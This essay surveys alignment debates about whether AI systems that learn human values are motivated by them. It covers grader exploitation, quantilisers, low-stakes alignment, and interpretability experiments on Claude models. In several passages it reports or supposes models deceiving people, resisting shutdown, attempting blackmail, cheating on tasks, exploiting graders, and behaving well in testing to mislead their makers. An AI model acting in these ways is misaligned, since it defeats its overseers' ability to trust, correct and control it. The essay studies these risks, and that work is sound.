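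## Having an accurate concept and being motivated by it

An AI could have a perfectly accurate concept of human values and never act on it, just as a con artist can understand what a victim cares about without caring about it too. How much we can infer about an AI's behaviour from Grace's comparison with faces therefore depends on whether "learning human values" means having an accurate concept of them or being motivated by them.

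### Three meanings of "learning human values"

A machine models human values if it can predict what people will want, approve of or regret. It scores outcomes by those values if its makers can describe an outcome and get a rating that matches human judgement. It is motivated by them if it chooses actions because they are good, even when it could act otherwise without penalty.

A con artist can understand a victim's values accurately, but only a friend would be motivated by the victim's interests. If the con artist had to say truthfully whether each investment on offer was good for the victim, the victim could use the answers to score the investments, but the con artist's motives would be the same. Similarly, a classifier can sort good outcomes from bad ones without having any motivation.

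Generated faces are mainly evidence that a network can model typical examples of a complicated thing. They are weaker evidence that a network can score examples accurately, because a score has to be accurate for whatever a search finds. They provide very little evidence about motivation, because a face generator never has to choose between making a face and pursuing another goal.

Training a face generator shapes what it does as well as what it represents, which is a point in Grace's favour. Engineers don't need a separate step to make it draw the faces it has learned about. But an AI that behaves well in training might do so because the behaviour is good or because it is rewarded, and its makers could tell which only in cases where good behaviour and rewarded behaviour differ.

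### The objection that knowledge was never the problem

In the October 2022 discussion of Grace's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objected that a superintelligent AI would understand human values as well as it understood physics or engineering but wouldn't care about them, so getting an AI to understand them had never been the difficulty. Habryka had been explaining this to people almost every two weeks for a decade.

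Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that programmers have to give an AI its goals at the start, when they don't fully understand human values themselves. The AI may later become clever enough to see what they meant, but it will still act on the goals they wrote. Telling it to adopt better goals once it understands what they meant doesn't solve the problem, because that instruction is also part of the original program and needs a criterion for "better", which the programmers may get wrong.

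Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a MIRI research agenda that uses human evolution to illustrate the difference between understanding a goal and being motivated by it. People know that natural selection, the process that created them, "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but this doesn't make them abhor contraception.

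### What Yudkowsky predicted

Cannell replied that Habryka was confusing two ideas. One, which neither side disputed, is that an AI will learn about human values as it learns about the world, but that this won't make it care about them. The other is Hibbard's plan to train a recogniser of happiness first, then use it as the goal of a more capable AI. In Yudkowsky's story of the molecular smileys, the AI cares completely about the score it was given, so the failure comes from the score.

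Zack M. Davis found support for Cannell in "Magical Categories". Yudkowsky writes there that the real problem is communicating boundaries to an AI, while novices think it is coercing the AI to do what people want. On Davis's reading, the AI won't care about goodness because its makers failed to teach it what goodness is. If networks can learn goodness from labelled examples, or come much closer than seemed possible in 2008, the strategic picture changes. Davis concluded only that humanity might die for somewhat different reasons, not that alignment is easy.

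The same essay mocks the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Davis thought the mockery had aged badly, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Habryka answered that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that plays Go, depended heavily on searching through possible moves. But one of AlphaGo's networks, without search, had won 85% of its games against a program that ranked as a strong amateur. Habryka then agreed that a network could probably learn to play decent chess from examples alone.

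The essay also makes an argument that neither side discussed much. Suppose Hibbard did teach an AI a concept that covered exactly the expressions he would call smiles. Yudkowsky predicts that the AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies. This AI has an accurate concept and is motivated by it, but its makers chose the wrong concept. So the essay describes at least two ways to fail, learning an inaccurate concept and being given the wrong one, and neither involves an AI that doesn't care about its assigned goal.

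Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But he argues that they expected two other things to be hard: building an explicit function that rates outcomes as people would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and attributed the first difficulty to everything Mickey's instructions left out. Barnett also points out that Bensinger's genie cares very much about the function its makers gave it, and is indifferent only to what they meant, so a better function would have helped.

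By 2023, the language model GPT-4 could give reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users intended. Barnett concluded that getting an AI to rate outcomes about as well as an average person was proving easier than MIRI had expected, although nobody had worked out how to get an AI to care about good outcomes.

The weakness in this argument is its standard. Barnett mentions that early writers on AI risk also foresaw "edge instantiation", where the option that best satisfies a stated goal is often an extreme one that its makers would reject. The high-scoring nonsense that Christian and colleagues found shows that sensible answers to ordinary questions are little evidence against this problem.

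The historical record partly supports both sides. In 2008, Yudkowsky described learning boundaries as the central problem, so success at learning them removes some of the original case for pessimism. But MIRI later warned, well before modern language models, that understanding the intended goals would not be enough.

### Whether understanding arrives in time

Habryka conceded some of this. Davis's quotations were better evidence than Cannell's, and Yudkowsky's view might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. Habryka also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 picked up vague human concepts while remaining incompetent at many other tasks. Habryka then separated three claims that the argument had run together:

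1. Weak AI systems will have great difficulty learning concepts such as happiness, and training them on smiling people will produce something monstrous.
2. By the time an AI understands what people really want, they will probably have little control over its training.
3. Even if people had a perfectly clear goal for an AI, they wouldn't know how to make the AI pursue it.

A standard example of the third claim is an AI that maximises diamonds. "Diamond" is a far simpler concept than "happiness", but nobody knows how to make an AI want diamonds rather than, say, sensor readings that indicate diamonds.

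Cannell accepted the claim about weak systems but thought the claim about diamonds was confused. He argued that if a network has learned a very clear concept of the goal, engineers can use it to score the futures an AI predicts, and the AI will then pursue the goal. Habryka asked how that would work in practice, since a classifier that recognises happiness in video frames gives a separate AI a reason to produce certain frames, not to make people happy. Cannell answered that engineers could score predicted states of the world, perhaps described in text. This helps only if the AI's predictions are honest and the descriptions leave out nothing important.

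The claim about timing matters most for Grace's argument, because an accurate concept of goodness is useful only if the AI learns it while people can still shape its goals. Early writers expected AI to learn it late. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability before it matched humans at science in general, and that they changed some of their models of AI because it did.

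Models have therefore come to understand everyday moral judgements while their developers can still retrain them. In 2022, Habryka said that GPT-3 gave "dumb and incoherent" answers about happiness. A year later, GPT-4 was answering ethical questions reasonably.

Habryka, however, had in mind the stricter standard of what people would want after long reflection, and relied on an argument Yudkowsky had made in the comments on "Magical Categories". An AI trying to manage people will learn what they approve of, but the category useful for this will include bribes, deception and appeals to authority alongside good moral arguments. People never finish reflecting, so the conclusions they would reach don't affect their behaviour, and an AI can predict that behaviour without working those conclusions out. Habryka added that a language model has little need to work them out to predict internet text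 either. But Yudkowsky also thought that the step from an accurate model of people to their idealised morality might be short, and that programmers could perhaps take it themselves.

A less ambitious plan is to use AI to supervise more capable systems. An AI might understand "being helpful" or "being conservative" well enough to do this long before anyone can say what people would ultimately want. The plan requires an AI that understands a few ordinary concepts like these and is motivated by them. Habryka thought it looked better in 2022 than it had in 2008.

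### Concepts that come before motives

In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before they are trained to behave as assistants, because developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith grants that a model could have these concepts without being motivated by them, but argues that having them so early makes it more likely that they will structure its motives.

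Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection. Selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. It gave them substitute desires instead, such as those for sugar and sex. A developer who rewards honesty is in a better position, because the model already has a concept of honesty that training could lead it to value.

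This is plausible because making more use of an existing concept probably takes fewer changes to a network's weights than building a new one. But a model trained on human writing also learns about flattery, sounding honest, and what a judge is likely to approve of. If judges reward an answer because it sounds honest, training could strengthen any of these concepts. Concepts learned early may therefore make an AI's motives more likely to be ones people can recognise, without making them much more likely to be the right ones.

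As evidence from behaviour, Carlsmith notes that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well, and that their good behaviour extends reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, their reasons have mostly been recognisable, such as completing a task or protecting a value like harmlessness. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. Carlsmith argues that people who count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

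Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, also admits that researchers who look inside models may report the concepts they recognise and miss the rest. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that a proper understanding of current models would reveal alien motives that lead to alien behaviour in realistic situations, and finds some of their recorded reasoning creepy. Carlsmith's optimism about such models rests largely on a separate argument, that an AI's motives can be less accurate if it follows instructions than if it optimises the future.

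### Turning up a concept inside a language model

Researchers can test whether a concept affects a model's behaviour by changing its activity directly. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. To steer a model, researchers take the list h at some layer and replace it with

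h + s × L × v,

where v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, L is the usual length of h, and s is the strength. With a strength of 0.5, and a direction at right angles to h, this turns h by about 27 degrees.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very large collection. One feature was active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned this feature up, the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the altered model suggested spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it.

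Templeton and colleagues found that when they set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. That value is far outside the range on which the later layers were trained, so the result resembles the oversaturated pictures that come from too much guidance. It shows that the feature strongly affects what the model writes, but not that the unaltered model cares about the bridge. Similarly, turning up a feature for honesty might produce a model that constantly talks about honesty instead of an honest one.

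A more recent experiment bears more directly on motivation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represents 171 emotion words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its internal activity over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activity varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as wording. For example, the direction for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the dose in an otherwise identical message was 1,000.

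They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to have low ones (−0.74).

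To test whether the directions caused these preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues added them at a strength of 0.5 while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 212 points above an opponent wins about 77% of the time, and one rated 303 points below wins about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each direction had predicted the model's original preferences.

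That match is better evidence than the bridge experiment, because it suggests the model's ordinary choices depend on these directions or on something close to them. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions affect how often the model cheats on tasks, attempts blackmail or flatters users. A concept that a model learned from human writing can therefore influence how it acts as an assistant, as Carlsmith's argument requires.

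But a concept can influence a choice without being a motive. In the preference test, the model stated which activity it would prefer and didn't have to give anything up. Adding "hostile" to an activity might make the model like the activity less, or it might make the model read the activity as hostile, which would change its beliefs but not its motives. The emotion directions also mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represents the assistant's own emotional state, though the model can look back at earlier text to keep track of one. A motive such as honesty would have to guide choices across many situations, so it might lie in how the model's weights connect concepts to actions rather than in the activity of any one direction.

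Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing the features they found for lying and deception, warning that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A more direct test of motivation would put a model in situations where lying would benefit it and go undetected, then suppress its representation of deception. If the model normally told the truth but lied once the representation was suppressed, its honesty would depend on recognising deception. Researchers would still need to find out whether it avoided deception as an end in itself or because it associated deception with punishment.

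## Whether a learned value has to withstand maximisation

The worry about extremes assumes that a capable machine will choose whatever action its learned values score highest. If it does, those values have to be accurate even for the oddest action it could think of. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this assumption in a series of essays in late 2022. Turner agrees that a search for the highest score will find mistakes in the scoring, but thinks an AI can care about something without running such a search.

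### Caring about work and caring about grades

Turner imagines a mother whose child keeps getting into trouble at school. She can make the child care about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The choice makes no visible difference at first, but it matters more as the child gets cleverer. Suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and so slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the gym. A child who cares about her evaluations will start spending time there. A far cleverer child with the same goal might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would earn a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, under the child's mental model of her. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for those symbols.

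The child who cares about evaluations illustrates a design Turner calls grader-optimisation. The AI proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the AI's only goal is a high score. The grader could be a person, a device, or a calculation of how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent AI.

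The problem does not depend on how complicated the goal is. Turner expects a superintelligent AI to exploit a grader for planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses just as it would exploit a grader for human flourishing. If that is right, the problem comes mainly from the design rather than from the fragility of human values.

### Values that direct a search

Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) treats a value as an influence on decisions. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it, or planning to get some when they are hungry. They would still like candy if they lost a few of these habits, or if a different level of hunger prompted the planning. But there may be nothing in their brain whose maximum corresponds to a life with plenty of candy. A scientist who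 searched for the experience that most excited the candy-related neurons would probably find something bizarre, as the search on monkeys' face cells did, even though the person really does like candy.

Turner applies this to an AI that values diamonds:

1. The AI chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. It can also predict where a line of thought will lead. It could study better ways to synthesise diamonds, or it could imagine in detail a hostile superintelligence that might trick it into approving a worthless plan.
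3. It predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds.
4. It therefore thinks about synthesis.

This AI can still make mistakes, just as a researcher in a bad mood might pass over the best of three projects, but it isn't searching for the largest mistake it could make. On this view, Soares's challenge about the maximally face-like image tests something an AI with good values would have no reason to do.

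The argument is persuasive about motives, but Turner has not yet worked out how such an AI would plan. A preliminary program in the essay starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and keeps a change if it raises the predicted number of diamonds. It stops when it can't find another improvement. This is still a search guided by a learned score, so with enough time and imaginative enough changes, it could reach plans whose predicted scores are badly wrong. The AI is supposed to prevent this by foreseeing its own mistakes, but Turner acknowledges having no satisfactory program for that part.

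### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Turner's warning about graders was important but disputed the conclusion. He argued that a useful AI has to produce plans that have been strongly selected for good results. Even if the AI considers only two or three plans, some earlier process must have made those plans promising. In any such system, the selection may favour something slightly different from what people wanted.

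With Turner's design, this can happen when people instil the value. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Similarly, a trainer might reward an AI for making "pretty, transparent rocks" that are all diamonds during training. Much later, the AI might fill the universe with clear quartz. It would not have made a mistake by its own standards, so its wish to avoid fooling itself would not prevent this.

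Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. One person obsessed with diamonds might prefer pink ones and another white, but Turner expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds. Shah agreed that losing one small part of a value would do little harm, but worried about training that teaches a different value. Turner's examples resemble misweighting, which often does little harm, while the quartz resembles a false high score.

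Shah also doubted that the two designs differ as much as Turner thinks. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a way to make its factories 0.001% more efficient, but the process leaves impurities. The AI then has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Its search for efficiency tests the boundary of its concept, much as a search for high grades tests a grader. A grader could also be better than Turner assumes. If it could examine the AI's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan, it might catch every mistake that this AI could exploit.

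One reader pointed out that Turner was discussing how an AI thinks once it has its values, while Shah was also concerned with how it gets them. Turner's argument removes one source of pressure on learned values, an AI's desire for a high score. But an AI that wants more of what it values may still look for it in unfamiliar places.

In a separate discussion, a reader gave a human example of this. Someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer simulation can revive them later. All their experience of saving lives involved living bodies, and in evolutionary terms the plan looks like a loophole, yet they are sincerely trying to save lives. An AI that values diamonds might similarly arrive at an easily made imitation that its concept happens to include. Another reader answered that an AI looking for diamonds would study how diamonds form or ask a jeweller,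 and would have no particular reason to look into imitations. This seems right for an AI that wants a few diamonds. The argument is less reassuring for an AI that wants as many as possible, because that AI has a reason to prefer anything that its concept counts as a diamond and that is much easier to make.

### Whether values become goals

A commenter on Turner's essay argues that the distinction between having values and maximising a goal may disappear as an AI matures. Suppose a pandemic closes the school, and the hard-working child moves to a tropical island to live with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never enforces discipline. Classroom habits are of little use there, but the child can notice what they were for, adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal, and plan how to avoid the new distractions.

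The commenter expects highly capable AIs to do this with all their values and eventually combine them into a single goal, which could be very different from the original values. A kind person who dislikes killing and enjoys cheering people up might conclude that only total happiness matters, and then do terrible things to increase it. An AI that initially valued keeping humans around might likewise decide that this value had really served some more abstract purpose that didn't require humans.

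Someone replied that people use their existing values to decide whether to adopt a new goal, and that few kind children give up their kindness when they become reflective adults. Even people who take up utilitarianism seem to make most everyday decisions as they did before. This is reasonable evidence about people, but people have little power to redesign their own minds.

Turner has an imaginary Soares raise a related objection. If becoming more intelligent means considering more options, it should bring back the danger of choosing an overrated one. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds would not make itself more intelligent in a way it expected to lead it astray. This answer assumes that the AI can tell in advance which changes would do so.

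### Following instructions instead of governing the future

Carlsmith accepts more of the argument from value fragility than Turner does. Carlsmith agrees that if an AI optimises extremely hard for a long-term goal, the result will be roughly worthless to humans unless the goal is exactly right or gives real weight to something that is. Carlsmith also accepts that current methods will probably not produce a goal that accurate. But developers don't have to build an AI they would trust to run the whole future. They can aim for one that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power, which Carlsmith thinks leaves much more room for error.

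Image classifiers make mistakes on adversarial examples that would not fool a person, but they are reliable enough for many uses, including on some kinds of picture that were not in their training data. Carlsmith contrasts recognising unfamiliar pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. Recognition probably requires a less accurate concept, because it does not involve searching for the image that the concept rates highest.

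Carlsmith thinks that refusing to misbehave is more like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI might learn a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that matches honesty throughout training and differs only in some strange cases. This AI may still refuse to lie whenever lying would be dangerous, just as two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice.

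An AI that is also pursuing an ambitious goal can still look for harmful plans that its filter misses. Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI forbidden to gain power in one way will find a similar way that the rule does not cover. The risk grows with the number of harmful plans available. If a filter catches each one with 99.9% probability, independently, and 10 are available, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If 10,000 are available, about 10 will get through on average, and an AI that searches thoroughly for the most effective plan may find one of them. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as shape its motives, and is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, for which this is still practical.

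The comparison with classifiers has other limits, most of which Carlsmith acknowledges. An AI that could destroy civilisation has to be far more reliable than one that labels photographs. An AI with plans of its own might also behave well during testing to mislead its makers, which a classifier doesn't do. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on superintelligent AIs whose motives nobody understands, even if they have followed instructions so far.

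Yudkowsky has also changed his emphasis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his 2025 book with Soares does not rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to be likely to produce "that kind of close miss". He now expects an AI whose values are roughly right on the training distribution but reach their maximum somewhere very different from where people hoped, rather than an AI that has every human value except one or two. This version of the argument is harder for Grace to answer, but it still concerns what happens when an AI maximises its values. Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument that an AI with a slightly wrong disposition to follow instructions would probably turn catastrophically against people.

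### Quantilisers

Another approach is to let an AI use its learned score but limit how hard it searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a precise version, the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there, worked out in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to its weight. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1%.

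*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random pick is probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, whereas hard optimisation might select the rotten one.

The limit on harm is easy to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution means scaling up what remains by 1/q, so the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

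expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × h(a).

A quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a trusted person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

This holds however much the score overrates the disaster. The penalties that keep an image generator close to its original version don't give the same guarantee, because a high enough false score can outweigh them. MIRI adds that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. A reader of *Explained simply: quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which developers of language models already follow.

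Quantilising also has an advantage over the simpler approach of accepting any plan that is good enough. An AI that follows the simpler approach could build a second AI that maximises the score, since that plan is good enough. A quantiliser is unlikely to choose this plan if it is very rare under the trusted distribution.

But the same limit applies to good plans. The next table shows the highest possible chance of choosing a disastrous plan whose base rate is one in a million, and of choosing a brilliant plan so unfamiliar that its base rate is one in a trillion.

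| q | Disastrous plan | Brilliant, unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | No limit | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | No limit | No limit |

Any q small enough to make the brilliant plan likely is too small to protect against the disaster. Gao expected most good futures to look very strange to people today. If so, a safe quantiliser would almost never choose the actions that lead to them. It could still be very useful for work that people already do fairly well.

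The protection also weakens if the AI quantilises each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.01, the probability of a given three-step sequence can rise by a factor of 100³, or a million, enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can also fail if the score leaves out benefits and so underrates some actions. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so that the hidden effects average zero. If the score happens to favour the harmful half, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. The limit on harm still holds, but the trusted distribution's average did not show how much harm it contained, because the benefits offset the harms.

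Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. One task rewarded a car for being far to the right, although the goal was to reach a finish line quickly. An AI that maximised this score stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, an AI rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of moving along. In the third, a pinball game, an AI learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, which earned points in a way the designer did not want.

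Quantilisers that learned from recordings of people did better at the real task than the maximisers in all three cases. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the leaning task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because each quantiliser was a network trained on a limited set of recordings, so it only approximated an ideal quantiliser.

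It is also unclear how to build a quantiliser for more important work. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimisation will be worthwhile, since it restricts an AI's planning even where strong planning would be safe. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead an AI optimises. It cites experiments in which language-model agents trained on an overseer's approval, rather than on distant outcomes, avoided multi-step schemes for exploiting their reward.

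### When average accuracy is enough

The accuracy a learned value needs also depends on how much harm one mistake can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average quality of decisions matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. A situation can be low-stakes only if no AI can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

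Under these conditions, unfamiliar cases are much less of a problem. When the AI meets a new kind of case, it may handle it badly for a while, but its makers can add the new cases to its training and correct it before the losses become large. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is for the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, to grow no faster than

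ρ × k × √T.

If ρ is 1 and k is 10, and we ignore a constant factor, the total loss is about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Researchers can prove limits of this kind for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, although Christiano knows of no experiments that contradict the general picture.

A website that shows generated faces is low-stakes, because engineers can retrain the generator after someone reports a bad face. But if a single mistake could permanently remove people's control over the future, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and good average performance would not be reassuring. Grace's evidence from faces is therefore much more useful for AIs whose mistakes people can reverse.

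An AI that learns from bad judgements can be unsafe even when the stakes are low, because retraining corrects only the errors that people recognise. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Such a world could still deteriorate through changes that each seemed harmless if people could not understand what their AIs were doing.

Developers can lower the stakes somewhat, for example by requiring human approval before an AI does anything irreversible, or by retraining it more often. But some of the work people want from advanced AI may involve decisions that nobody can undo. Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem, and has not found an equally precise way to state it.
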